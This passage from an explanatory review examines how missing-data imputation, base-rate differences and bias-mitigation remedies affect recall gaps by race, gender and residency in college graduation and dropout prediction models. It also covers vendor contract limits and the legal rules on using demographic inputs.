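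This explanation is uncertain because the deletion test set had only 19 Black students, 13 of whom graduated, so the 95% interval for that 68% is 46% to 85%. Gándara and colleagues also deleted incomplete records from this survey, using fewer inputs, and 56% of the Black students they kept had graduated. Deletion may therefore not always favor students who graduate. The experiment also tested the two treatments on different students, so we can't tell from it whether imputation itself caused the wider gap. A fairer test would train one model on complete records and another on imputed ones, then score the same students with both.

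The counts also allow a rough check on dropout recall if we assume that the model correctly predicted 90% of graduates in every group, which fits the finding that equal opportunity barely changed. The number of students predicted to graduate then determines how many dropouts the model missed. After deletion, dropout recall would be 37% for white students and 45% for Black students, an 8-point gap that depends on only six Black students who dropped out. After imputation, it would be 38% and 59%, a 21-point gap. This increase would be in the direction that Gándara and colleagues found.

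This agrees with the papers' finding that predictive equality, the measure based on leavers, became more unequal after imputation. But it conflicts with Anahideh and colleagues' explanation that more unsuccessful Black and Hispanic students were wrongly predicted to succeed. With the counts above, the model would have missed a larger share of Black leavers than of white leavers only if graduate recall had been about ten or more points lower for Black students than for white students.

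The researchers also tried to simulate future students by randomly altering test records, changing only race in some runs and everything except race in others. In the 2021 results, gaps shrank after both changes, and the researchers compare this to a society that has removed unequal access to education. The comparison is weak because random changes break the link between race and the rest of the record, so the alteration itself makes the groups alike. The runs therefore do not show how a real cohort with better schooling would fare. Anahideh and colleagues note that the model performed similarly poorly for every group once they had altered all the inputs. The 2024 article, however, reports a significant loss of accuracy and fairness after imputation when only race changes.

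### Why a filled-in value can be worse for one group

Jeong and colleagues used a simple case to work out when imputation is less accurate for one group than another. The analyst has no other data about the students and must fill every blank with the same number. Within each group, values are missing completely at random. Let q_A and q_B be the shares of all blanks that belong to groups A and B, m_A and m_B the groups' true averages, and V_A and V_B their variances, which measure how spread out the values are.

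The number that minimizes the average squared error is q_A m_A + q_B m_B, the average of the missing values. The average squared error is then

group A: q_B²(m_A − m_B)² + V_A

group B: q_A²(m_A − m_B)² + V_B.

Because q_A + q_B = 1, the difference between them is

|(q_A − q_B)(m_A − m_B)² + V_B − V_A|.

In the formula, error can differ between groups for three reasons: one group has more of the missing values, the groups have different averages, or one group's values are more spread out. A difference in spread is enough by itself, but the other two matter only together. If the averages are equal, it makes no difference which group has more missing values, and if each group has half of them, different averages increase the error equally for both.

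For example, suppose high school grades average 3.2 in group A and 2.8 in group B, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.6, and group A has 80% of the missing grades. The single fill-in value with the lowest mean squared error is 3.12, which is on average 0.08 too low for group A and 0.32 too high for group B. The mean squared error is 0.256 for group A and 0.462 for group B, and about half of the difference comes from the greater spread in group B. A graduation model would then tend to overestimate the chance of graduating for group B students with missing grades, so it would miss more of those who leave.

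The theorem concerns errors in the filled-in values. Their effect on recall also depends on how much weight the model gives that input. Real imputation methods use other data about the student, which reduces the error, but not necessarily equally for both groups.

Another risk arises when a university fills blanks differently from the developer who trained the model. Jeong and colleagues prove that the gap between groups can then grow by at most

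K(p_A D_A + p_B D_B),

where K is the largest possible loss from one prediction, p is the share of a group's records with a blank, and D measures from 0 to 1 how much the two methods' results differ in that group. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, 20% of group A and 10% of group B have a blank, and the methods produce completely different values, a model with no gap in training could have one of up to 30 points in use. A university that buys a model could face this problem if the vendor does not explain how it fills blanks.

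Their last theorem is that no imputation method suits every family of models. They say a method suits a family if at least one model in it can be both accurate and nearly equal across groups on the filled-in data. They then describe two families where no method suits both.

The proof uses an extreme case in which everyone in group A graduates and nobody in group B does. The first input is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and the second is missing for every student. Models in one family predict graduation when the first input is high, so their predictions are wrong whatever values the analyst fills in for the second. Models in the other family use only the second input, and they can predict perfectly if the analyst fills in a high value for group A and a low one for group B.

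This proves the theorem, but the first family fails because its models ignore the filled-in value, so the example shows little about imputation. A small change makes it stronger. Suppose one family predicts graduation when the second input is high and the other when it is low. The first needs high filled-in values for group A and the second needs low ones, so each family has a suitable imputation method that fails for the other. Real models are rarely this rigid, and a training algorithm that can learn whether a high input raises or lowers the prediction would avoid both failures. In practice, an analyst should choose the imputation method by testing it with the model that will use it.

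Jeong and colleagues' experiments support this lesson. They combined several existing algorithms for reducing group differences with two ways of filling in missing values, the mean and nearest neighbors, and neither was best in every case. On criminal justice data, one algorithm did much better with the mean, but on census data it did slightly better with nearest neighbors.

They also built a set of decision trees that accept missing values and penalize unequal errors. On the ninth-graders' data, the trees predicted whether a pupil would score in the top half on a math test. They were more accurate than the alternatives when the analyst tolerated a larger gap in false negative rates, but another algorithm could reduce that gap further, to about one percentage point. Because the trees differ from the alternatives in both features, the experiment does not show how much accepting missing values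 helped.

### Whether the choice of method matters

The finding that the imputation method hardly affects the gaps seems to conflict with *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022). Caton, Malisetty and Haas used three common test datasets on income, credit and reoffending, none of them about students. They deleted 1%, 5% or 10% of the values at random from randomly chosen columns, filled the blanks with nine methods, and trained three types of model. With 100 repetitions, this produced 208,800 results.

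The imputation method and the type of model both had a statistically significant effect on every measure of fairness and accuracy, and the best imputation method depended on the model. The share of deleted values usually had no significant effect. With so many results from the same three datasets, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so these tests are little help in judging whether a difference would matter to a university. Nezami and colleagues judged the size of the differences from charts.

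The two methods that stood out in the larger study were the only two that filled in categories, such as a type of job. The methods that filled in numbers produced similar results. Caton and colleagues point out that the datasets have fewer categorical columns, which helps explain why the two category methods ranked close to having no missing data. The studies therefore conflict less on numerical inputs than they first appear to.

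Caton and colleagues found mixed effects of imputation on fairness, although they conclude that it made every model less fair than complete data did. With most of the numerical methods, the equal opportunity gap moved closer to zero for the logistic regression and the support vector machine. They did not test deletion, which many student success studies use, so they could not compare it with imputation.

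There is little other evidence on this in education. Choi, Lam and Mendes, in *Comparison of Data Imputation Performance in Deep Generative Models*, cite a review of imputation papers published between 2017 and 2024 that found only two about education. They tested newer methods, which train neural networks to generate realistic records, on data from 1,936 students in an online course at the Open University in Britain. They randomly removed 20% to 80% of the scores on four assessments. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into plausible data, produced scores closest to the originals.

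Removing scores at random leaves out a common reason for real blanks. Choi, Lam and Mendes point out that exam scores can be missing because a student has dropped out. Such a blank is a strong sign of dropout, and filling it with a realistic score hides that sign. The blank can also make a model look better than it is if it appears only after the student has left, when an adviser can no longer help.

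### Recall for students with incomplete records

None of the graduation and dropout audits discussed so far compares recall between students with and without missing data. The audits by Anahideh, Nezami and their colleagues compare racial groups before and after imputation. In Virginia's community colleges, the bias against new students involves short academic histories, and the researchers measured it between Black and white students. The Dutch register study found worse predictions for children without a registered father, but it used a measure that combines all four cells of the confusion matrix, not recall alone.

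The closest direct test is a master's thesis on admissions, *Missing Fairness* (Fricke, 2020), which used self-reported applications to American law schools to check an earlier finding that records with missing values are usually fairer than complete ones. The measured bias between demographic groups was significantly smaller among the records with missing values. Because this compares groups only within the incomplete records, a model could treat men and women with missing values equally and still miss most of the graduates in both groups.

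The bell-curve formulas used earlier to test the effect of graduation rates can at least show what to expect. Suppose 70% of students graduate, the cutoff is 50%, and scores are calibrated both for students with complete records and for those with blanks. Suppose also that the evidence separates graduates from leavers by one standard deviation in complete records but by only 0.7 standard deviations in records with blanks.

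| | AUC | Graduate recall | Dropout recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 0.76 | 91% | 36% |
| Records with blanks | 0.69 | 94% | 19% |

Missing values raise graduate recall slightly and cut dropout recall almost in half. With less evidence, the model gives most students a score near the group's 70% graduation rate, so few fall below the cutoff. If only 40% of students graduated, graduate recall would instead fall from 54% to 41%, and dropout recall would stay at about 82%. A hypothesis that recall is lower for students with incomplete records therefore needs to specify the outcome and the base rate.

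This also limits how much missing data can explain about the racial gaps. If Black students have more missing values, and more than half of Black students graduate, missing values alone should make their dropout recall lower than white students', but the American audits mostly found it was higher. Miscalibrated imputation could produce either result. Gándara and colleagues removed every student with missing values for their main results, so missing values in the test records cannot have caused those gaps. The deletion could still have affected the gaps by changing which students remained.

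Because recall figures leave out deleted students, they can also hide a gap. Suppose a university applied the survey researchers' deletion rule to its own students, and its model had a dropout recall of 60% for every group it scored. If students who leave have complete records as often as others in their group, the model would score 17% of the Black students who leave and 24% of the white ones. It would flag 10% of all Black leavers and 15% of white ones, but an audit of only the scored students would find no recall gap.

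## What attempts to close the gaps have achieved

Developers can try to close a recall gap by changing the training data, the training process, or the model's scores. Each remedy acts on a different possible cause, so whether it works is also evidence about why the gap exists. For example, if a model misses Black graduates because the training data included too few of them, giving those students more weight should help.

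### Changing the data or the training

Gándara and colleagues tried four techniques for closing the gaps in their models built from national survey data. The techniques needed exactly two groups, so they put white and Asian students in one and Black, Hispanic and multiracial students in the other. They measured the effect on each racial group separately. The results below are for the random forest, which had missed a larger share of Black and Hispanic graduates than of white ones.

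Reweighting makes some students count for more than others during training. If 70% of all students graduate but only 56% of one group do, each graduate in that group counts as 0.70/0.56, or 1.25 students, and each non-graduate as 0.30/0.44, or 0.68. In the weighted data, graduation is no longer linked to group. Reweighting barely changed the gaps, and Gándara and colleagues conclude that a shortage of successful minority students in the training data is not a key cause. Balancing the training data also did little in Virginia or in the physics courses. Reweighting doesn't change students' grades or test scores, so the model can still give lower scores to a group whose records are weaker on average.

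The disparate impact remover shifts the values of each input in the student records until they have a similar distribution in both groups, while students keep their rank within their own group. It narrowed the gap in graduate recall between white students and the other groups, and worked best for Black students. Asian students kept much of their advantage. Since the gaps shrank when the inputs differed less between groups, they must come partly through the inputs. That fits the first explanation, because different graduation rates produce a gap only when the scores reflect them. It would fit just as well if the inputs understated what some students can do.

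Removing group differences from a model has a price. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, calculate the smallest possible increase in a model's average squared error when its predictions must have the same average in two groups and it cannot use group membership:

p₀p₁Δ²/R²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of the students, Δ is the gap that the best model would predict, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the model's other information explains. With shares of 80% and 20%, a gap of 15 points and an R² of 0.2, the increase in squared error is 0.018. For comparison, a model that gave every student a 70% chance of graduating would have a squared error of 0.21 if 70% did graduate.

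The added error goes in one direction for each group. Predictions for the group that is behind are too high on average, so a system that offers help to students with low predictions offers this group less help. Hounzinhin and colleagues studied tutoring software rather than graduation prediction, but an advising list works the same way.

The third remedy, exponentiated gradient reduction, builds a fairness condition into training. It trains the model repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the examples that would bring it closer to meeting the condition. It was the most effective of the four remedies and narrowed the gaps for Black and Hispanic students on all four of the researchers' measures, including those based on graduate recall and dropout recall, but it did not close them. Like the first two remedies, it lowered accuracy by only one or two points.

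The training also helped Hispanic graduates more than Black graduates. In the earlier calculation, different graduation rates were enough to explain the lower recall for Black graduates but not for Hispanic graduates, whose scores may have been too low. Training can correct scores that are too low with little loss of accuracy, but to remove a gap caused by graduation rates, it has to override accurate scores. This may explain the better result for Hispanic graduates, although the experiment did not test it.

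Such results can vary widely between datasets. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation*, Lin and Stinar changed the training data to try to reduce gender gaps in predictions on four sets of student grades. They measured the average odds difference, which is the average of the gap in recall for students who pass and the gap in false positive rates. Among 395 Portuguese school pupils taking math, reweighting the training data cut this difference from 0.27 to 0.04 and slightly raised the AUC. Among 145 students in higher education, it cut the difference from 0.15 to 0.07, but the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.60.

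Altering the inputs also cut the difference in math to 0.04, but the model's AUC was 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Lin and Stinar write that all four methods reduced bias in math, yet one of the four, which adds synthetic students, raised the average odds difference to 0.32. The smallest dataset contains only 15 women who passed, so changes of this size in that dataset could be due to chance.

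### An unexplained gain in accuracy

The fourth remedy that Gándara and colleagues tried was a meta-classifier, a second model trained to correct the first. It narrowed the gaps in both kinds of recall for Black and Hispanic students, though the gaps in dropout recall varied more between splits. The researchers also report that it raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, which would bring it from about 77% to between 87% and 94%.

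The article's main text links the better predictions for Black and Hispanic students to the higher accuracy, but does not explain the higher accuracy. A fairness condition restricts a model, so the model cannot fit its training data better than the best unrestricted model of the same type. The restriction may slightly improve predictions for new students if the original model had learned chance patterns in the training data. But four very different algorithms had all reached about 77% with the same 27 inputs, which suggests that those inputs contain little more information about who graduates.

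A jump this large could occur if the outcomes had leaked into the second model's inputs, or if the researchers had tested it on students from its training data. Nothing in the article shows that either happened. The smaller gaps are as uncertain as the accuracy, because a model that is right about nine students in ten leaves little room for a recall gap between groups. The same caution applies to one of Lin and Stinar's results, in which altering the inputs raised the AUC for a physics course from 0.63 to 0.89.

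### Six adjustments at an Ontario college

A college that buys its model can usually adjust only how it uses the scores. McConvey and colleagues tested six such adjustments on their replica of the Ontario college's early warning system and measured the effects on held-out students. Students who completed the program in the allowed time count as graduates, and all others count as dropouts.

Before any adjustment, the model's graduate recall was 3.5 points higher for women than for men, and its dropout recall was 15.5 points lower. Graduate recall was also higher, and dropout recall lower, for international students than for domestic students, and for students aged 25 or over than for younger ones. Among students who did not complete, the model flagged 57% of those under 25 and 33% of those over 35.

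In every comparison, the group with higher graduate recall completed more often. The published rates imply that 78% of women and 69% of men completed. With an AUC of 0.86 and a 50% cutoff, the bell-curve formulas from the earlier section predict that this difference in completion alone would put women 4 points ahead of men in graduate recall and 12 points behind in dropout recall. Those figures are close to the reported gaps, so different completion rates explain most of the recall gaps between women and men at this college.

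The table gives graduate recall, then dropout recall, in percent.

| Adjustment | Women | Men | Domestic | International |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 / 43.9 | 93.1 / 59.4 | 92.1 / 56.2 | 98.1 / 43.7 |
| One new cutoff for everyone | 97.7 / 39.1 | 94.9 / 55.0 | 94.8 / 50.1 | 98.1 / 43.6 |
| Scores recalibrated for each group | 96.6 / 43.9 | 93.1 / 59.4 | 92.1 / 56.2 | 98.1 / 43.7 |
| Borderline students relabeled by group | 94.1 / 50.4 | 89.4 / 65.9 | 88.3 / 61.6 | 98.3 / 41.8 |
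| Predictions reversed where a "bias score" is high | 99.8 / 16.3 | 99.5 / 26.6 | 92.1 / 56.2 | 97.8 / 44.9 |
| Predictions corrected for the smallest group | 96.6 / 43.9 | 93.1 / 59.4 | 92.1 / 56.2 | 99.0 / 22.7 |
| Separate cutoffs for equal prediction rates | 59.3 / 87.9 | 63.5 / 88.2 | 62.9 / 83.6 | 50.0 / 91.3 |

Recalibrating the scores for each group tests whether the model scores one group too low. If it did, recalibration would have moved many students in that group across the cutoff. It changed no predictions for women or men, which suggests that the scores near the cutoff were already about right for both. The test is not conclusive, because the method also uses data from other groups, which may have kept the new scores close to the original ones. It reveals little about residency, because the researchers had already calibrated domestic and international students separately.

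Two adjustments favored international students, even though the model already predicted success for 92% of them and only 76% of domestic students. Both methods, as the researchers implemented them, treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one, and there were fewer international students than domestic students. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and cut that group's dropout recall from 43.7% to 22.7%. It would have left about 580 more struggling international students off advisers' lists.

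The other method relabels students whose predicted chance of success is between 40% and 60%, marking those in the smallest group as likely to succeed and everyone else as at risk. For gender, the smallest group was 42 students whose records listed neither male nor female. The method predicted success for four more of them but moved nearly 1,700 women and men onto the at-risk list, which lowered graduate recall for both women and men.

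McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods, this time treating the group with the lowest predicted success rate as disadvantaged. The relabeling method now favored domestic students. The other method changed no predictions, because the researchers had adapted it to correct predictions for a minority group. They caution that a low predicted success rate does not prove that a group is disadvantaged either.

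### What the changes mean for advisers

McConvey and colleagues give the example of a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers. Applying the published rates for women and men to this example shows how two adjustments would change the advisers' work.

| Per 3,000 new students | No adjustment | Predictions reversed by "bias score" | Separate cutoffs for equal prediction rates |
|---|---|---|---|
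| Students flagged | 530 | 185 | 1,550 |
| Students per adviser | 35 | 12 | 103 |
| Flagged, but would have completed | 110 | 10 | 860 |
| Did not complete and not flagged | 370 | 610 | 90 |

Reversing predictions almost closed the gap in graduate recall between women and men, but mainly by flagging very few students. A college that tracked only graduate recall would see both groups near 100% and might take this for progress, while advisers missed 240 more students who needed help. McConvey and colleagues call this fairness theatre, where the measures on a dashboard converge but the errors that students and advisers deal with stay the same or get worse.

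The separate cutoffs were set to predict success for half of every group. They identified most of the students who did not complete, but graduate recall fell to 59.3% for women and 50.0% for international students. An adviser who had to contact 103 students in the first weeks of term could not treat any of them as a priority. Much of this harm comes from the 50% target, since about three-quarters of the students complete. The college's usual cutoffs flag 8% to 25% of a group, and separate cutoffs within that range would do much less harm.

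### What vendor contracts rule out

The remedy that worked best in the national survey changes how the algorithm learns, so a college that buys its model cannot use that remedy. McConvey and colleagues write that vendors' contracts generally prohibit colleges from seeing or changing a model's training, parameters and structure. The college can combine the scores it receives with its own records of students' groups and outcomes. Staff at the Ontario college used a platform that chose the algorithm automatically, and they could improve the model only by adding more data.

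These limits also affect adjustments made after training. The published version of one method checks how a student's prediction would change if she belonged to a different group. This requires sending altered records to the vendor's model, so McConvey and colleagues had to train a substitute model to estimate the answer. They dropped a seventh method because it allows only two groups, and their data had four age categories. Running it once on domestic and international students would have taken months.

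They recommend that colleges negotiate contracts that disclose who was in the training data, require regular audits, and give the college the right to have the model retrained when its student population changes. They also warn that audit rights often achieve little, because colleges lack the expertise to use them and vendors cooperate only partly. A small college has little bargaining power in a market with only a few large vendors.

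### Separate cutoffs that equalize recall

Setting a separate cutoff for each group can close a recall gap completely. Suppose two groups have 1,000 students each, and a model's scores are perfectly calibrated in both.

| Score | Group A: students | Graduate | Group B: students | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45 | 9 | 180 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 90 | 36 | 180 | 72 |
| 0.6 | 245 | 147 | 280 | 168 |
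| 0.9 | 620 | 558 | 360 | 324 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 1,000 | 600 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the university flags everyone who scores 0.2 or 0.4. If it lowers the cutoff for group B to 0.3, it flags only the students in that group who score 0.2.

| | Group A, cutoff 0.5 | Group B, cutoff 0.5 | Group B, cutoff 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate recall | 94% | 82% | 94% |
| Dropout recall | 36% | 63% | 36% |
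| Students flagged | 135 | 360 | 180 |
| Flagged students who leave | 67% | 70% | 80% |
| Unflagged students who graduate | 82% | 77% | 69% |

Both recall gaps disappear, but 180 students in group B lose their flags. Of these, 72 would have graduated anyway, so their flags were mistaken. The other 108 drop out and lose any help a flag would have brought them.

The university could instead raise dropout recall in group A to 63% by flagging about 169 more students in that group, about 101 of whom would graduate.

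The scores stay calibrated, but the flags no longer mean the same thing in both groups. Students who score 0.4 have a 40% chance of graduating in either group, but only those in group A are flagged. An unflagged student has an 82% chance of graduating in group A and a 69% chance in group B, so an adviser who sees only the flags would be too optimistic about group B. Chouldechova's identity implies this trade-off when base rates differ.

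The Ontario rerun of the relabeling method comes close to testing such cutoffs on real students, because favoring domestic students with scores between 40% and 60% has the same effect as using a 40% cutoff for domestic students and a 60% cutoff for international students.

| | Domestic, before | Domestic, after | International, before | International, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate recall | 92.1% | 94.8% | 98.1% | 95.7% |
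| Dropout recall | 56.2% | 50.1% | 43.7% | 53.8% |
| Students flagged | 24.4% | 20.6% | 8.4% | 11.9% |

The gap in graduate recall fell from 6 points to 1, and the gap in dropout recall fell from 12.5 points to under 4 and changed direction. Overall accuracy, calculated from these rates, dropped by less than half a point, and the total number of flags fell slightly. But the model flagged about 510 fewer domestic students who did not complete, and about 280 more international students who did not complete. It flagged an international student with a 55% chance of completing but not a domestic student with a 45% chance.

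This result supports the first explanation for the residency gap. If the records had been much less informative about one group, moving the cutoffs could not have brought both kinds of recall so close together with so little loss of accuracy.

Outside higher education, separate cutoffs have a mixed record. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, used a standard tool to set such cutoffs for eight datasets on subjects such as credit, health care and Portuguese school pupils. Narla measured gaps in prediction rates, not in recall. The cutoffs narrowed 9 of the 14 gaps wider than 20 points, and widened 3 of the 4 narrower than 5 points. Each of the five failures among the wide gaps became an improvement when Narla either left out very small groups or set the cutoffs on data the model had not been trained on. A university that chooses cutoffs from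 its training data could therefore make a gap worse.

The tool also decides some cases partly by chance, because it may be impossible to meet the fairness condition exactly with one cutoff per group. Narla noticed this when identical runs produced different predictions. At a university, two students from the same group with the same score could get different predictions, and an adviser could not explain why.

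### Whether race and gender should be inputs

Separate cutoffs require the university to know each student's group when it makes a prediction. Some developers instead give the model race or gender as an input, and researchers disagree about whether they should.

The main argument for including demographic attributes such as race is accuracy. If discrimination worsens one group's outcomes in ways that the other inputs don't capture, a model without race will give that group the wrong scores. For example, adding race to Virginia's course model reduced its overestimates of Black students' chances of success. The other argument is Yu and colleagues' objection to "colorblind" models.

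*Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* makes three main arguments against this practice. First, advisers can act on attendance or late assignments but cannot change a student's race. Second, when race and attendance are correlated, the algorithm may give race some of the weight that attendance would otherwise have, so the adviser learns less about what to do. Third, if a program raises a group's graduation rate, a model that learned from earlier students will keep marking that group's members as high risk.

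The second argument is that the outcomes can be biased. One early course model predicted grades better when it included a demographic variable. Its developers later revealed that the variable was race, and that students from a historically disadvantaged group had received lower course grades than others with the same assignment grades and participation. The model may have learned how instructors graded, and telling those instructors that the students are at risk could confirm the beliefs behind the grades. The model can also harm students from advantaged groups, for example by rating a white student from a wealthy family as low risk while he is failing his courses.

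The third argument is that one racial label can cover people with very different histories. In Seattle's schools, nearly 40% of the students recorded as Black or African American speak a language other than English at home. A model that relies on the label may become more accurate for typical members of the group but less accurate for the rest.

The article also responds to the criticism that leaving race out of a model is colorblind. Doing so can make unequal treatment look like individual failure, but including race can lead staff to blame a group's culture. The article discusses using demographic data to check a model and also to constrain its training, as in the most effective method that Gándara and colleagues tried. It describes the second use as promising but not proven. A model trained this way can learn from group labels in past records without needing the label of the student it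 is scoring.

Whether a model should use demographic inputs depends partly on what its predictions are for. According to the article, these inputs do less harm when the stakes are low or the student makes the final choice, as with suggestions of where to apply, but in admissions they could exclude groups that have been excluded before. The Virginia results show the opposite risk in advising, where students whose chance of success is overestimated get less help.

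In a report for the testing company ACT, Sanchez (2025) found that excluding race and ethnicity from models of college success introduced no notable bias. Ordinary logistic regression also did better on fairness measures than a more complex model designed to be fair. ACT sells the test whose scores the report recommends using, so these findings need independent confirmation.

In Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Algorithmic Bias Continues to Impact Minoritized Students*, Gándara and Anahideh instead recommend adding variables that better predict success for minority students, and a measure of campus climate is one possibility. Better inputs should narrow a gap that comes from uninformative records, so adding them would directly test the second explanation, which none of the remedies above did.

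### What the law says about treating groups differently

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in US programs that receive federal money, and Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 prohibits sex discrimination in federally funded education. Neither mentions prediction models. Narla lists both as laws that may apply to such models in education, but leaves open which systems they cover. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so a university would find it very hard to defend a separate admissions cutoff for each racial group. The case did not concern advising lists.

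The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organizations to process data on racial or ethnic origin only under specific exceptions. Sex is not in this protected category, although EU equality law prohibits sex discrimination in many settings. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies systems that decide admission to education or evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. It lets their developers process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This permission does not by itself make separate cutoffs for each group lawful.

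The six adjustments were tested in Canada. McConvey and colleagues write that human rights rules there allow the use of demographic data to promote equity, and that the legal concern is whether the results discriminate.
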